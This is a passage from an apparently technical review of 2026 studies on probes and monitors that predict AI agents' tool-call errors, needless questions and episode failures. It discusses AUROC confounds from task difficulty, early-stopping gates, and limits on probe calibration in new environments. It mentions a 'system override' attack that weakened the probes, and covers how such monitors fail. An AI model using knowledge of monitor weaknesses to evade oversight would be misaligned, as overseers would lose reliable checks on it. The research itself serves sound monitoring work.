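*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) extended the Amazon work to 18 models, testing each on 750 requests from the Berkeley benchmark. Its linear probes read the last token of the call. For most models, excluding those that made too many errors, the probes had AUROCs above 0.80 at most layers. Probes did best in the middle to late layers, so reading only the last layer may have reduced the Amazon probe's performance.

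The researchers also trained probes on some kinds of error, such as wrong values and missing arguments, and tested them on others, such as invented tool names. AUROCs stayed above 0.75 for many models. They conclude that the probes detect incorrectness in general.

The programming language of the request is a simpler explanation for much of this. Qwen3-8B made 84 errors, 59 of them on the 150 Java and JavaScript requests and only 25 on the 600 Python requests. A detector that flagged every Java or JavaScript request would catch 70% of the wrong calls and flag 14% of the right ones, for an AUROC of 0.78. It would also seem to transfer between kinds of error if both kinds were more common in those languages. Separate results for each language would settle the question, but Yeats and colleagues don't report them.

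Even at these AUROCs, probes that caught 90% of wrong calls also flagged about 34% of correct calls by models with 70 billion parameters, and 50% to 60% of correct calls by models with about 8 billion.

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes only on ordinary runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, travel, Slack messages and office work, sometimes under attack. They kept whole tasks out of training and compared the probes with the average entropy of the token probabilities in each call. The table gives AUROCs for ordinary runs and for "system override", the attack that reduced the probes' performance most.

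| Model | Probe, ordinary | Token entropy, ordinary | Probe, system override | Token entropy, system override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.621 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.575 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.431 | 0.758 |

Token entropy did better than the probes in every case, but after correction for multiple comparisons the difference was clear only for Qwen2.5-14B under system override, where the probe ranked wrong calls as safer than right ones. Under two other kinds of attack, the probes did about as well as in ordinary runs.

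The test put the probes at a disadvantage. They read the last token of the prompt, before the call began, while the entropy came from the finished call. They also had only 1,027 training examples across all three models, which the researchers divided further by the step of the task. The held-out tasks used the same four groups of tools as the training tasks, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar tools.

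### Asking a question or acting

Before writing a tool call, an agent may have to choose between acting and asking the user for clarification. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied this choice in a small artificial environment in *Human Interventions as Labels*. The agent sees a request such as "Ship the Sam draft now" and a list of three items, and must either name an item to act on or ask one question. The error studied is asking a question when only one item fits the request.

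Five of the 13 model families tested asked needless questions about clear requests but also sometimes acted directly, as the study required. Four of the five models asked needlessly on 84% to 90% of clear requests, and Phi-4 did so on 36%. A linear probe at the last token of the prompt predicted whether the model would ask, with an AUROC of at least 0.997 for every model.

The researchers gave this result little weight because of a control that many probing studies lack. A classifier that used only the prompt's content, including its words and the position of the right item, scored 0.93 to 0.99 on Qwen2.5-3B. The models always gave their most likely reply, so the prompt fully determined what they did. A nearly perfect probe score therefore isn't evidence that the probe found anything beyond the text.

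Each scenario had two versions with identically worded requests but different items, which made the request clear in one version and ambiguous in the other. Both versions went into the same part of the data, so no scenario appeared in both the training and test data. The pairs provided a close comparison for another probe, which predicted whether the request was ambiguous, but not for the probe that predicted needless questions, because its examples of asking and acting came from different clear requests.

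The researchers also shuffled the labels and retrained the probes five times. The retrained probes should score at chance if the test is sound, and a higher score would reveal leakage between training and test data. This control can't rule out that the original probes rely on superficial but predictive clues in the prompt, because shuffling also breaks the link between those clues and the labels.

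### What the causal test adds

To find out whether the model used what the probe had found, Zavattari and colleagues changed the hidden state and watched the reply. They took the probe's direction d, scaled to length 1, and moved the hidden state h along it:

h′ = h + (t − h·d)d

The new state has the value t along d and is otherwise unchanged. Suppose the average value along d is 5 when the model asks and 1 when it acts. The milder change sets t to 1, and the larger one sets it to −3, twice as far from 5. The table shows how often each change made the model act when it had been about to ask unnecessarily.

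| Model | Test cases | Milder change | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 74 | 20% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 76 | 12% | 83% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 79 | 20% | 72% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 81 | 16% | 95% |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 75% | 100% |

Changes along random directions had no effect at the same layers. But the team tried these only with the milder recipe, which moves the hidden state very little along random directions, so the test doesn't show what a random change as large as the stronger recipe's would do. The replies are better evidence that the larger change didn't just disrupt the model, since 95% of Qwen's replies acted on the correct item.

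The probe's direction isn't always specific to needless questions. On Gemma, a direction derived from instructions to always or never ask flipped all 76 cases with the milder change, while the probe's direction flipped nine.

The same method showed that a model's hidden state can contain information the model doesn't act on. In four of the five models, the ambiguity probe correctly classed the requests as clear even when the model went on to ask. In the two models tested this way, changing the hidden state along the ambiguity direction had almost no effect on whether the model asked.

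Disagreement between the two probes can therefore serve as a warning. On Qwen, the team changed the hidden state only when one probe indicated that the request was clear and the other that the model was about to ask a question. Failures in 200 test episodes fell from 86–95 to 16–24. However, the agent also acted on two to four more requests that really were ambiguous, which may be a more serious mistake than asking a needless question.

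### Checking the environment directly

A program can detect some of an agent's false assumptions about its environment without a probe. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, examined 4,398 runs by coding agents and found that 44% contained at least one call that relied on a false assumption, most often that a missing file or software module existed. Their program works out what a call requires and checks the environment before the call runs. In tests, 94% of its alarms were correct, and it caught about 72% of such calls, typically in 1.5 milliseconds.

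A check like this might have found the missing folder before Gemini CLI moved the files. But it covers only requirements a programmer anticipated. In the online shop where choosing a colour resets the size, the colour button exists and works, so the call violates no requirement even though the agent's expectation is false.

A probe might detect the agent's uncertainty about what the button does, but none of these experiments tested this. To test it, researchers would have to record the agent's prediction before each call, compare it with the result, and train the probe to predict mismatches. They would then have to run the probe on tools absent from its training data and check whether it predicts mismatches better than the token probabilities of the same calls.

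## Probes that predict the failure of a whole agent episode

An agent can often correct a bad tool call before it ruins the task. Ruan and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict whether the whole episode would fail, so that a system could stop it early and save computation. In their best case, stopping early saved 60% of the tokens while letting about 90% of the successful episodes finish. A later study found that such early predictions may mostly reflect how hard the task is rather than how a particular attempt is going.

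### Two text environments and three small models

The main experiments used TextCraft, in which an agent makes an item by following multi-step recipes, and WebShop, the simulated shop described earlier. Ruan and colleagues ran Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for 800 episodes per model in each environment. These were eight attempts at each of 100 tasks in TextCraft, with up to 20 rounds per attempt, and four attempts at each of 200 tasks in WebShop, with up to 10 rounds per attempt.

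For each of the first six rounds, a separate logistic regression predicted whether the episode would fail from the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action. In TextCraft, the round-1 probe already had an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, useful predictions came later. The AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B was 0.591 at round 1, 0.896 at round 3 and above 0.92 after that. The probes for Llama were near chance for the first two rounds.

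The team compared the probes with a monitor that did not use hidden states. Its five inputs were the average log-probability of the tokens in the current action, the same average for earlier rounds, the number of tokens generated, the length of the text so far, and the number of earlier rounds in which the environment returned an error message. This monitor was barely better than chance in round 1 and became informative around round 3 or 4. When the system was set to keep 95% of successful episodes, the monitor saved 9.9% of tokens for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, and the hidden-state probes saved 41.6%. Adding the monitor's five inputs to the probes did not improve them.

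However, these five summary numbers leave out almost everything the agent wrote. A stronger baseline would be a text classifier trained on the full transcript, like the one that matched the hidden-state probe on logic puzzles. The comparison shows that hidden states contain more information than the five numbers, but some of that extra information could also be in the text.

### A sequence of stopping gates

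Each probe controls a gate that stops the episode if the predicted risk of failure exceeds a threshold. The main danger is stopping an episode that would have succeeded. Ruan and colleagues therefore set a target for recall, defined here as the share of eventually successful episodes that pass every gate, not the share of failures caught.

This share depends on how much the gates' errors overlap, as well as on each gate's error rate. Suppose two gates would each stop two of 100 successful episodes. If they would stop the same two, 98 episodes remain, but if they would stop four different ones, only 96 do. With six such gates, between 88 and 98 would remain.

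The team therefore measured the recall of whole sequences. Each of the six gates could have one of six recall levels from 85% to 100%, where 100% switches the gate off, giving 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations. They used a fifth of the tasks to set the thresholds and another fifth to find the combination that saved the most tokens while keeping recall at least two percentage points above the target. They tested that combination on the remaining tasks and repeated the process with 20 random splits. The table shows the average share of tokens saved.

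| Environment and model | Best single gate, 90% recall | Sequence of gates, 90% recall | Sequence of gates, 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

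A sequence of gates helps because stopping earlier can save more computation, but later gates often have better information. The search can make the gates stricter at whichever rounds suit a particular model. Giving every gate the same recall level saved at most 8.3%.

Average recall stayed within 2.4 points of the target, but individual splits varied more. In a separate check on TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, recall fell below the target in up to four of the 20 splits, depending on the target. Without the two-point margin, recall fell below the target in up to 12 splits.

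### How many successes a guarantee needs

The margin gives no formal guarantee. To get one, Ruan and colleagues propose fixing the gates and testing them once on new episodes. Suppose n of the new episodes are successful and the gates let all n through. If the true recall were ρ, the probability of this result would be ρⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that recall is at least ρ, this probability must be no more than 5%:

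ρⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore ρ ≤ 0.05^(1/n)

With n successful episodes, 0.05^(1/n) is the highest recall that anyone can certify, however good the probe is.

| Recall to certify | Successful episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 98% | 149 |
| 99% | 299 |

These are minimum numbers. If the gates stop one successful episode in the sample, certifying 99% requires 473 successes instead of 299. An agent that succeeds in a fifth of its attempts needs about 1,500 episodes to produce 299 successes.

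The guarantee also assumes that later episodes come from the same distribution as the sample. A certificate from one online shop is therefore not valid in another, where an agent would have to complete many orders successfully before it could be certified.

The formula also treats the successes as independent, which is doubtful when several come from the same task. If a probe mainly detects hard tasks, the gates will tend to stop all attempts at a task or none, so 299 successes on 50 tasks are weaker evidence than 299 successes on different tasks.

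### A third environment with newly fitted probes

Ruan and colleagues also tested the method in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with 477 episodes per model from 120 tasks. The early probes had an AUROC of 0.815 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.764 for Qwen3-1.7B. But at a 95% recall target, the gates saved only 10.7% of tokens for the larger model and 2.4% for the smaller one. The smaller model succeeded in just 106 episodes, too few to justify strict thresholds, so the method erred on the safe side and rarely stopped an episode.

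The team fitted new probes and thresholds on ALFWorld episodes, which they say is necessary whenever the data shifts, so these results are not evidence that a probe transfers to a new environment.

Collecting labelled episodes in a new environment uses compute that the gates take many episodes to save. If N training episodes each use the average amount of compute and the gates then save a share s of it per episode, they make up for the training episodes after N/s further episodes, ignoring the compute needed to extract hidden states and run the probes. That is about 1,330 further episodes for 800 training episodes and a saving of 60.2%, and about 4,460 for ALFWorld's 477 training episodes and saving of 10.7%.

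### Hard tasks and failing runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, whose two-task example appeared earlier, measured the effect of task difficulty in collections of recorded runs in which the same model had attempted the same task several times. With a single model, pooled AUROC splits into two parts:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

where w is the share of success-failure pairs that come from the same task. (In collections with several models, a "same-task" pair must also come from the same model.) In their coding collections, w was less than 0.07%, so a predictor's ability to tell apart attempts at the same task had almost no direct effect on its pooled score.

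One collection contains about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama 3 models. The researchers trained predictors on features of the agent's behaviour, such as message lengths, errors and repetition. They compared these with a predictor that used only the model's failure rate on the task. For the pooled score, they excluded the outcome of the run being predicted from that failure rate.

| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
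|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in the first 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Behaviour in the first 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Behaviour in the first 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Behaviour in the first 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| The task's failure rate | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The last predictor shows that task difficulty can produce a very high AUROC, but it requires earlier attempts at the same task. On new tasks, a predictor that used only the task description and the name of the code repository had a pooled AUROC of 0.60, so these simple text features captured only a small part of that difficulty.

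In another collection, 67,000 runs by the larger model Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task AUROC of the behaviour features stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 even after 20 turns. The researchers also tested EarlyEval, a published monitor, on these runs. It reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, so it could not have been detecting problems with the run.

A second flaw can inflate published results. Some studies test a monitor after a fixed fraction of the run, such as 25%, but that point can't be identified during a live run because the final length isn't known yet. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a monitor called Automata, its AUROC was 0.63 at the 25% point and 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. Predicting failure from the run's final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.61.

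### Hidden states compared with run length

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested hidden states using runs from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026). Two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had each attempted the same 500 software repair tasks ten times. The researchers fed the recorded tokens back through the models, saved the hidden state of the last token the agent had written by the end of turns 1, 3, 5 and 10, and fitted linear probes at four layers. No task appeared in both the training and test data.

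The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. No result for Laguna was clearly different from chance. For Qwen, one combination of turn and layer reached 0.551 and remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

For Laguna, the best probe at each turn also had a lower pooled AUROC than a classifier whose only inputs were the number of tokens so far, its logarithm and the number of turns. This length classifier was ahead by 0.071 at turn 1, 0.093 at turn 3, 0.055 at turn 5 and 0.029 at turn 10. Its within-task AUROC was only 0.502 to 0.503, probably because early length depends heavily on the task description, which is the same for every attempt at a task. The hidden states encoded length very accurately, and one probe identified the code repository with an AUROC of 1.00.

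The study had enough data to rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.554 for the Laguna probes, but not a weaker signal such as 0.53. Other features of the experiment make the result less general:

- The researchers excluded Laguna runs longer than 16,000 tokens to save memory. Across the whole source dataset, the median run had 36,000 tokens, so the test probably left out many long runs.
- The probes learned from pooled labels, which reward recognising hard tasks. Training on differences between attempts at the same task might have found more. When the researchers tried this with behaviour features on the Llama runs, the within-task AUROC after five turns was still only 0.547.
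- A probe with 2,048 inputs that loses to three length measures may be overfitting. The researchers checked that their method could detect a feature that encoded the outcome directly, but that is a much easier test than finding a faint signal.

Silva and colleagues had reported much better results from their data, though for a different label. Their probes predicted whether the agent's current program passed its tests, with an AUROC of up to 0.83. Probes for the program's future state stayed above chance about 25 steps ahead, then levelled off at about 0.52 on one benchmark and 0.60 on the other. Task difficulty could produce this plateau, because it doesn't change as the agent works. Silva and colleagues held out whole tasks but did not compare attempts at the same task.

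### How much of the first study's signal is difficulty

Ruan and colleagues kept all attempts at a task on the same side of each split, but a probe could still learn that items with long recipes are usually hard to make. Their study includes neither a baseline that uses only the task nor a within-task AUROC.

Their pooled AUROCs are not enough to answer the question, because nearly all the pairs of one success and one failure used to compute them come from different tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its eight attempts at each of the 100 TextCraft tasks. Each task then provides 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs, or 1,600 in total. Pooling all the attempts gives 400 × 400 = 160,000 pairs, so only 1% come from the same task. Unequal success rates would make that share smaller. For WebShop the maximum is 0.5%. If the cross-task AUROC stayed the same, raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1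 would increase TextCraft's pooled AUROC by at most 0.005.

The high AUROCs in round 1 of TextCraft are the most likely to reflect task difficulty, since the agent has taken only one action and its prompt already contains the task description. The later rise in WebShop, from 0.591 to 0.896 in two rounds for Qwen3-1.7B, is harder to explain by difficulty because the shopping request was available from the start. The probe may have detected that the attempt was going wrong, or it may have picked up information about the task from the shop's pages, such as search results with no suitable product, which every attempt might encounter.

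A real run-level signal is more plausible in the TextCraft and WebShop experiments because the models are small, with at most seven billion weights. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared 17 models in a third collection and found that failures were easier to predict within tasks for weaker models. The within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. These figures are noisy because the 17 models have only about 1,000 same-task pairs between them. Small models may fail in more obvious ways, for example by repeating an invalid action.

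However, a small model doesn't guarantee such a signal. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) tested a hidden-state probe on a 7B reasoning model that attempted each of 128 mathematics problems 256 times. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across problems. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, about chance.

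Bulut then removed each problem's average hidden state before training, so that the probe could learn only from differences between attempts. The probe's within-problem AUROC was at chance after four tokens but reached 0.556 after 32. Probes fitted to individual problems found a strong signal in three of the 22 problems. In two of those three, the failed attempts were much shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered with little reasoning. Hidden states can contain early signs that a particular attempt will fail, but on average these signs were weak.

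Task difficulty could account for most of the round-1 signal in TextCraft, while the later WebShop signal probably includes some information about the attempt itself. Every task has four or eight recorded attempts, so Ruan and colleagues could get a better answer from the existing data by comparing the scores of successful and failed attempts at the same task.

### When early stopping saves money

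If the aim is only to save computation, it matters less whether the probe is detecting task difficulty, because stopping an attempt at a task the agent can't complete saves tokens either way. But if difficulty is the main signal, it's better not to start the attempt.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared these two approaches by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. One policy chose tasks that needed few tokens and that a different model had often solved. Another took the tasks in order and stopped runs that looked likely to fail after five turns. On 250 of the Laguna tasks, the stopping policy solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than the choosing policy, depending on the budget. Adding the stopping rule to the choosing policy didn't help.

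They then simulated better monitors. A monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to improve on careful task selection with a budget of 10 million tokens, and 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they had tested reached 0.50 to 0.55. The simulation favours task selection somewhat, because the policy was given each task's average token use in advance. Task selection also cannot help an agent that has been given one particular job, such as ordering a shirt.

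For such an agent, the cost per success is a more relevant measure. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, calculate how stopping changes it:

new cost per success ÷ old cost per success = (1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

Here g is the share of the running cost that stopping avoids, m is the cost of monitoring as a share of the original running cost, and r is the share of successes lost. For the best TextCraft result, g is 0.602 and r is about 0.10. If monitoring is free, the ratio is 0.398/0.90 = 0.44, so each success costs 56% less. But if the probe mainly detects difficulty, the lost successes will mostly be on hard tasks, and the agent may never finish some of those tasks, however often it tries.

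### Monitors that read only the visible record

Liang and colleagues built a monitor for agents whose hidden states outsiders can't access. They finetuned small language models on coding runs with known outcomes to predict failure from the agent's three latest actions and their results. The monitor checks a run at step 5 and every three steps after that. At the first check, its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.65 for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on two coding benchmarks. These figures pool runs across tasks, so they may also reflect differences in task difficulty.

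The thresholds transferred less well than the ranking. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the researchers chose a threshold meant to stop at most 5% of successful runs. It stopped 1.0% of them on SWE-bench Verified but 27.8% on SWE-bench Pro, although the monitor ranked runs about equally well on both (0.622 and 0.614, comparing runs at points where they had cost similar amounts). Successful runs on Pro were longer, so they had to pass more checks, and their scores may also have been higher. Stopping runs reduced the cost per solved task on Pro by 24.2%, but the agent solved 104 tasks instead of 144.

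Claude Opus 5 predicted Sonnet's failures on SWE-bench Verified more accurately than the small monitor did (0.747 against 0.561), but using it made each solved task 35% more expensive. Its checks cost 45% as much as the runs themselves and avoided only 16% of the running cost. A hidden-state probe would avoid most of the cost of checking, if the operator has access to the model's hidden states.

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tried to control for task difficulty when training their monitor, a model that reads text and has only 0.6 billion weights. They trained it partly on pairs of successful and failed runs at the same task, taken from similar points in each run. They also trained it to predict how many of the tests the agent's current code would pass. The monitor raises no alarms in the first 20 steps, which fits the finding that signs of failure within a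 task tend to appear late.

With a target of stopping 5% of successful runs, this monitor saved 20.4% of tokens for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 11.4% for a rule based only on the number of steps. The monitor also saved at least 14.6% for three other agents without being retrained, although each agent needed a new threshold. This is evidence that the monitor transfers between models, but not that it transfers between environments, because all four agents worked on the same benchmark.

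Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* that visible behaviour predicted a web agent's failures about as well as token probabilities did. They counted signs of trouble such as repeated actions, loops and errors. They also asked the agent ten times at each step for its intention, its next action and the change it expected on the page, and measured how much the answers agreed. When they allowed the monitor to stop up to 20% of successful runs, the best version caught about 44% of failures, compared with 40% to 42% for a method based on token probabilities. They did not test hidden-state probes.

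They also tested transfer between five categories of website, such as shopping and travel. With the same amount of training data, training on the other four categories instead of the tested one changed the average AUROC by only 0.0005. This is encouraging, but the agents used the same kind of browser actions throughout. The expected page changes are also a form of consequence prediction, but the monitor checks only whether the agent's answers agree with each other, so it can miss an error that the agent repeats every time.

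### Failed episodes that could still have succeeded

An agent may work well for ten rounds and then make one serious mistake, so labelling every round of a failed episode as a failure can mislabel the early ones. Pan and colleagues asked a language model to find the first serious error that the agent never corrected, and labelled only the steps from that point on as failing. With a threshold of 0.5, monitors trained on these labels stopped about 28% of successful runs, compared with 87% to 93% for monitors trained on final outcomes. Some of this improvement comes simply from labelling fewer steps as failing, which lowers the monitors' scores in general.

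It is also hard to tell when a run has become hopeless. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents from intermediate points of failed runs and measured how often they then succeeded. They compared the results with the steps that four leading language models had labelled as the "first mistake". For 66% of these labels, the agent's chance of success did not fall at the labelled step, and the models identified the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers.

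A failed run can contain useful work. Wang and colleagues loosened their monitor's threshold, allowing it to stop about 25% of successful runs, and restarted the runs it stopped. When the new attempt began from scratch, Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.8% of the tasks, compared with 66.6% without any stopping. When the new attempt could use the code changes from the stopped run, the model solved 71.8%.

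## Predicting the consequences of actions in an unfamiliar environment

No published study appears to have trained a probe on errors in a language model's predictions of what its actions will do and tested the probe in an environment absent from the probe's training. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a core set of 120 papers and found no study of whether probes trained on factual questions can identify correct actions in long runs with tools.

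All the evidence below is therefore indirect. It covers how well language models predict the next state of an environment, and how well confidence signals work in small simulated worlds and on robots given new tasks. A short argument also shows that no probe can give the right probability in every new environment if the agent has seen nothing that reveals the rules.

### How often models predict the next state correctly

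A world model predicts how an environment will respond to an action. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as world models in five text environments: ALFWorld, WebShop, SciWorld (science tasks), TextWorld (text adventure games) and StableToolBench (the output of software tools). The model read the history of actions and responses, then wrote the environment's response to a new action. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly.

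| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.73% | 77.04% | 99.87% |
| SciWorld | 56.83% | 73.08% | 98.60% |
| TextWorld | 17.70% | 49.12% | 70.60% |
| WebShop | 58.80% | 56.65% | 79.05% |
| StableToolBench | 0.00% | 0.00% | 48.90% |

Giving Claude three examples helped it a great deal in SciWorld and TextWorld but not in WebShop. The paper's text reports WebShop accuracy with examples in the mid-50s, but only Claude scored that low, and the other six models scored between 62% and 66%.

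The small Qwen model did much better, but only after training on 40,000 recorded runs in each of ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld, and 70,000 in WebShop. An agent new to an environment has no such records. The ALFWorld and SciWorld figures also overstate how well an agent would predict, because the researchers gave the models a full description of the initial state, and an agent can't see inside a closed drawer. Exact matching understates accuracy in TextWorld, which can describe the same state in several ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is about a year old, so current models probably predict better.

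These differences in accuracy are large enough to make a probe poorly calibrated. Suppose a probe returns 0.77 for every prediction Claude makes after three examples. It would be almost perfectly calibrated in ALFWorld, but in TextWorld, where 49% of the predictions are right, its ECE would be 0.28. To avoid this, a probe would have to lower its scores in TextWorld without any labels from that environment.

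In *MLE-World* (2026), a language model predicts what a machine-learning program will output before anyone runs it. Its predictions were right more often when it gave a higher probability to its first output token, even for programs it had not seen in training. This signal takes little compute and can rank predictions by how likely they are to be right, at least in this setting. But it comes from output probabilities rather than hidden states, and new programs are a much smaller change than an environment with different rules.

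### Same text, different rules

The argument that limits every probe has three premises:

1. A hidden state depends only on the model's weights and the text up to that token.
2. A probe's score depends only on the hidden state.
3. Two environments can show an agent the same text up to the moment it acts, yet respond differently to the action.

If all three are true, a prediction gets the same score in both environments, even if it is true in one and false in the other.

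The first two premises describe how language models and probes work, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. The third is about environments and is easy to satisfy. Li and colleagues note that the true state of a text environment is richer than the description the agent reads. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about databases, which an agent can observe only partially, through its tools. Two shops could return identical order records but have different cancellation rules.

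Suppose an agent is about to delete a file and predicts that the file will go to a recycle bin. The probe gives this prediction a score of 0.9. In system A, such predictions are right 90% of the time, with a few exceptions such as very large files. System B usually deletes files permanently, so the same predictions are right only 20% of the time. If s is the score and q is the share of predictions that are right, the expected Brier score is

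q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s²

For system A this gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. For system B it gives 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.65, far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5.

The same formula can be rearranged as

q(1 − q) + (s − q)²

The term q(1 − q) is the error that remains even when the predicted probability is correct. The term (s − q)² is the penalty for a wrong probability, which is 0 in system A and 0.49 in system B. Any probe must give both systems the same score, so a different layer, more training data or a more complex probe can't remove the penalty in both. If the agent uses the two systems equally often, the best single score is 0.55, which gives an average Brier score of 0.2475. A predictor that was also told which system it was in could average 0.125.

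This limit applies equally to token probabilities, stated confidence and semantic entropy, since they all come from the same model given the same text. So it is not a reason to prefer any of them to a probe.

A probe could still give suitably cautious scores if its training covered many systems with different deletion rules. It could learn to return about 0.55 for a delete command when nothing in the text reveals the rule, and the agent would then have a reason to check. A probe trained only on systems like A would return 0.9, because its training would include no examples of other deletion rules.

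### Learning the rules from documents and results

The third premise fails if the agent's context reveals the difference between the systems. The agent might have read on a help page that deletion is permanent, or it might have deleted another file earlier and found the recycle bin empty. The hidden states for the two systems would then differ, and the probe could give different scores.

Earlier experiments give some reason to expect this, since P(IK) rose when researchers added relevant source material and a SEP's predicted entropy fell when they added passages containing the answers. But in those experiments the added text helped the model answer correctly. Here the model would have to detect that a help page contradicts its prediction. If it misses the warning and still predicts a recycle bin, the probe may not flag the error.

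The agent can also learn from what happens when it acts. *From Word to World* needed no human judges because the environment's response showed whether each prediction was right. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains an agent by comparing predicted states with actual ones. A separate model turns both states into lists of numbers, and a prediction counts as right if the lists are close enough, so a change of wording does not count as an error. This training raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate in ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%. Researchers could use the same right-or-wrong labels to refit a probe.

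A single result can be very informative if the agent already knows which rules are possible. Suppose it thinks systems A and B are equally likely, so its prediction about the recycle bin has a 55% chance of being right. It deletes a worthless test file and the prediction turns out to be false. The probability that it is in system B becomes

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89

The chance that its next such prediction is right is then 0.11 × 0.9 + 0.89 × 0.2, or about 28%. If the first prediction had been right, the chance would have risen to 77%.

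Refitting a probe takes far more data because the probe has thousands of weights and starts without a list of possible rules. When Ruan and colleagues moved to ALFWorld, for example, they fitted new probes on episodes from that environment. Adjusting only the constant b in the probe's formula takes fewer labels, but it moves every score in the same direction. If several predictions about delete commands turned out wrong, the adjustment would also lower the scores for predictions about opening files, which may be as reliable as before.

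Labels taken from the environment's responses can also be wrong. Both systems might respond to a delete command with "Done". If the agent doesn't check the recycle bin, its prediction will seem correct in system B too, and the probe will learn from a false label.

### The first irreversible action

An agent that wrongly predicts the result of an irreversible action, such as permanently deleting the only copy of a file, learns of its mistake too late to undo it. Documentation would help, but many systems have none for the relevant rule, or only outdated documentation. Testing the action on a worthless file helps only if the system treats the important file the same way, and some actions, such as sending a payment, have no harmless version.

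Labels from reversible actions are a poor substitute for labels from irreversible ones. A probe refitted on hundreds of correct predictions about opening and copying files may become more confident about all predictions, including those about deletion, even though none of the examples involved deletion. Using the refitted probe on deletions would be another distribution shift within the same environment.

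The agent can still compare the cost of a mistake with the cost of checking. If p is the probability that its prediction is right, L is the loss from a mistake and c is the cost of a check that settles the matter, checking is worthwhile when

(1 − p)L > c

Suppose replacing the file would take 100 minutes and checking the deletion rule would take one. With a score of 0.9, the expected loss is 10 minutes, so the agent should check. In system B the true expected loss is 80 minutes, but the decision is the same. A wrong score does harm here only if it is above 0.99. For high-stakes actions it may be safer to require a check whatever the probe's score.

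*Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) supports such checks. The paper calls them "environment probing", but they query the environment, not the model's hidden states. Its method chooses which beliefs to check based on how important, uncertain and old they are, and what else depends on them. In a simulated tool environment, 43.1% of the agent's final beliefs were correct with this method, compared with 31.3% when the agent made checks at regular intervals. More than half were therefore still wrong, but the checks did reveal errors that the agent's own reports of uncertainty had missed.

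### Warnings inside small world models

The closest experiment to the missing one used small world models rather than a language model. *Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, 2026) trained linear probes on world models for simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart. Each model has about 12 million weights and a hidden state of 256 numbers, which it updates after choosing an action but before observing the result, so a probe can give advance warning. The probe predicted whether the model's surprise at the result would be above the median.

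On new states from the familiar task, the probe had an AUROC of 0.863. An ensemble of five models, which treats disagreement between them as a warning, did about as well (0.868). But the ensemble was much better at telling unfamiliar states from familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.966 compared with 0.49 for the probe, which is about chance.

An unfamiliar state can still be easy to predict, so 0.49 does not measure how well the probe detects errors in such states. It does mean that the probe's output did not indicate when a state was unfamiliar. On the cart task, a running count of recent surprises, with older ones counting for less, accounted for about 80% of the variation in the probe's score. Such a signal becomes useful after several surprises. It would be low when an agent first entered a new environment, which is when the agent most needs a warning.

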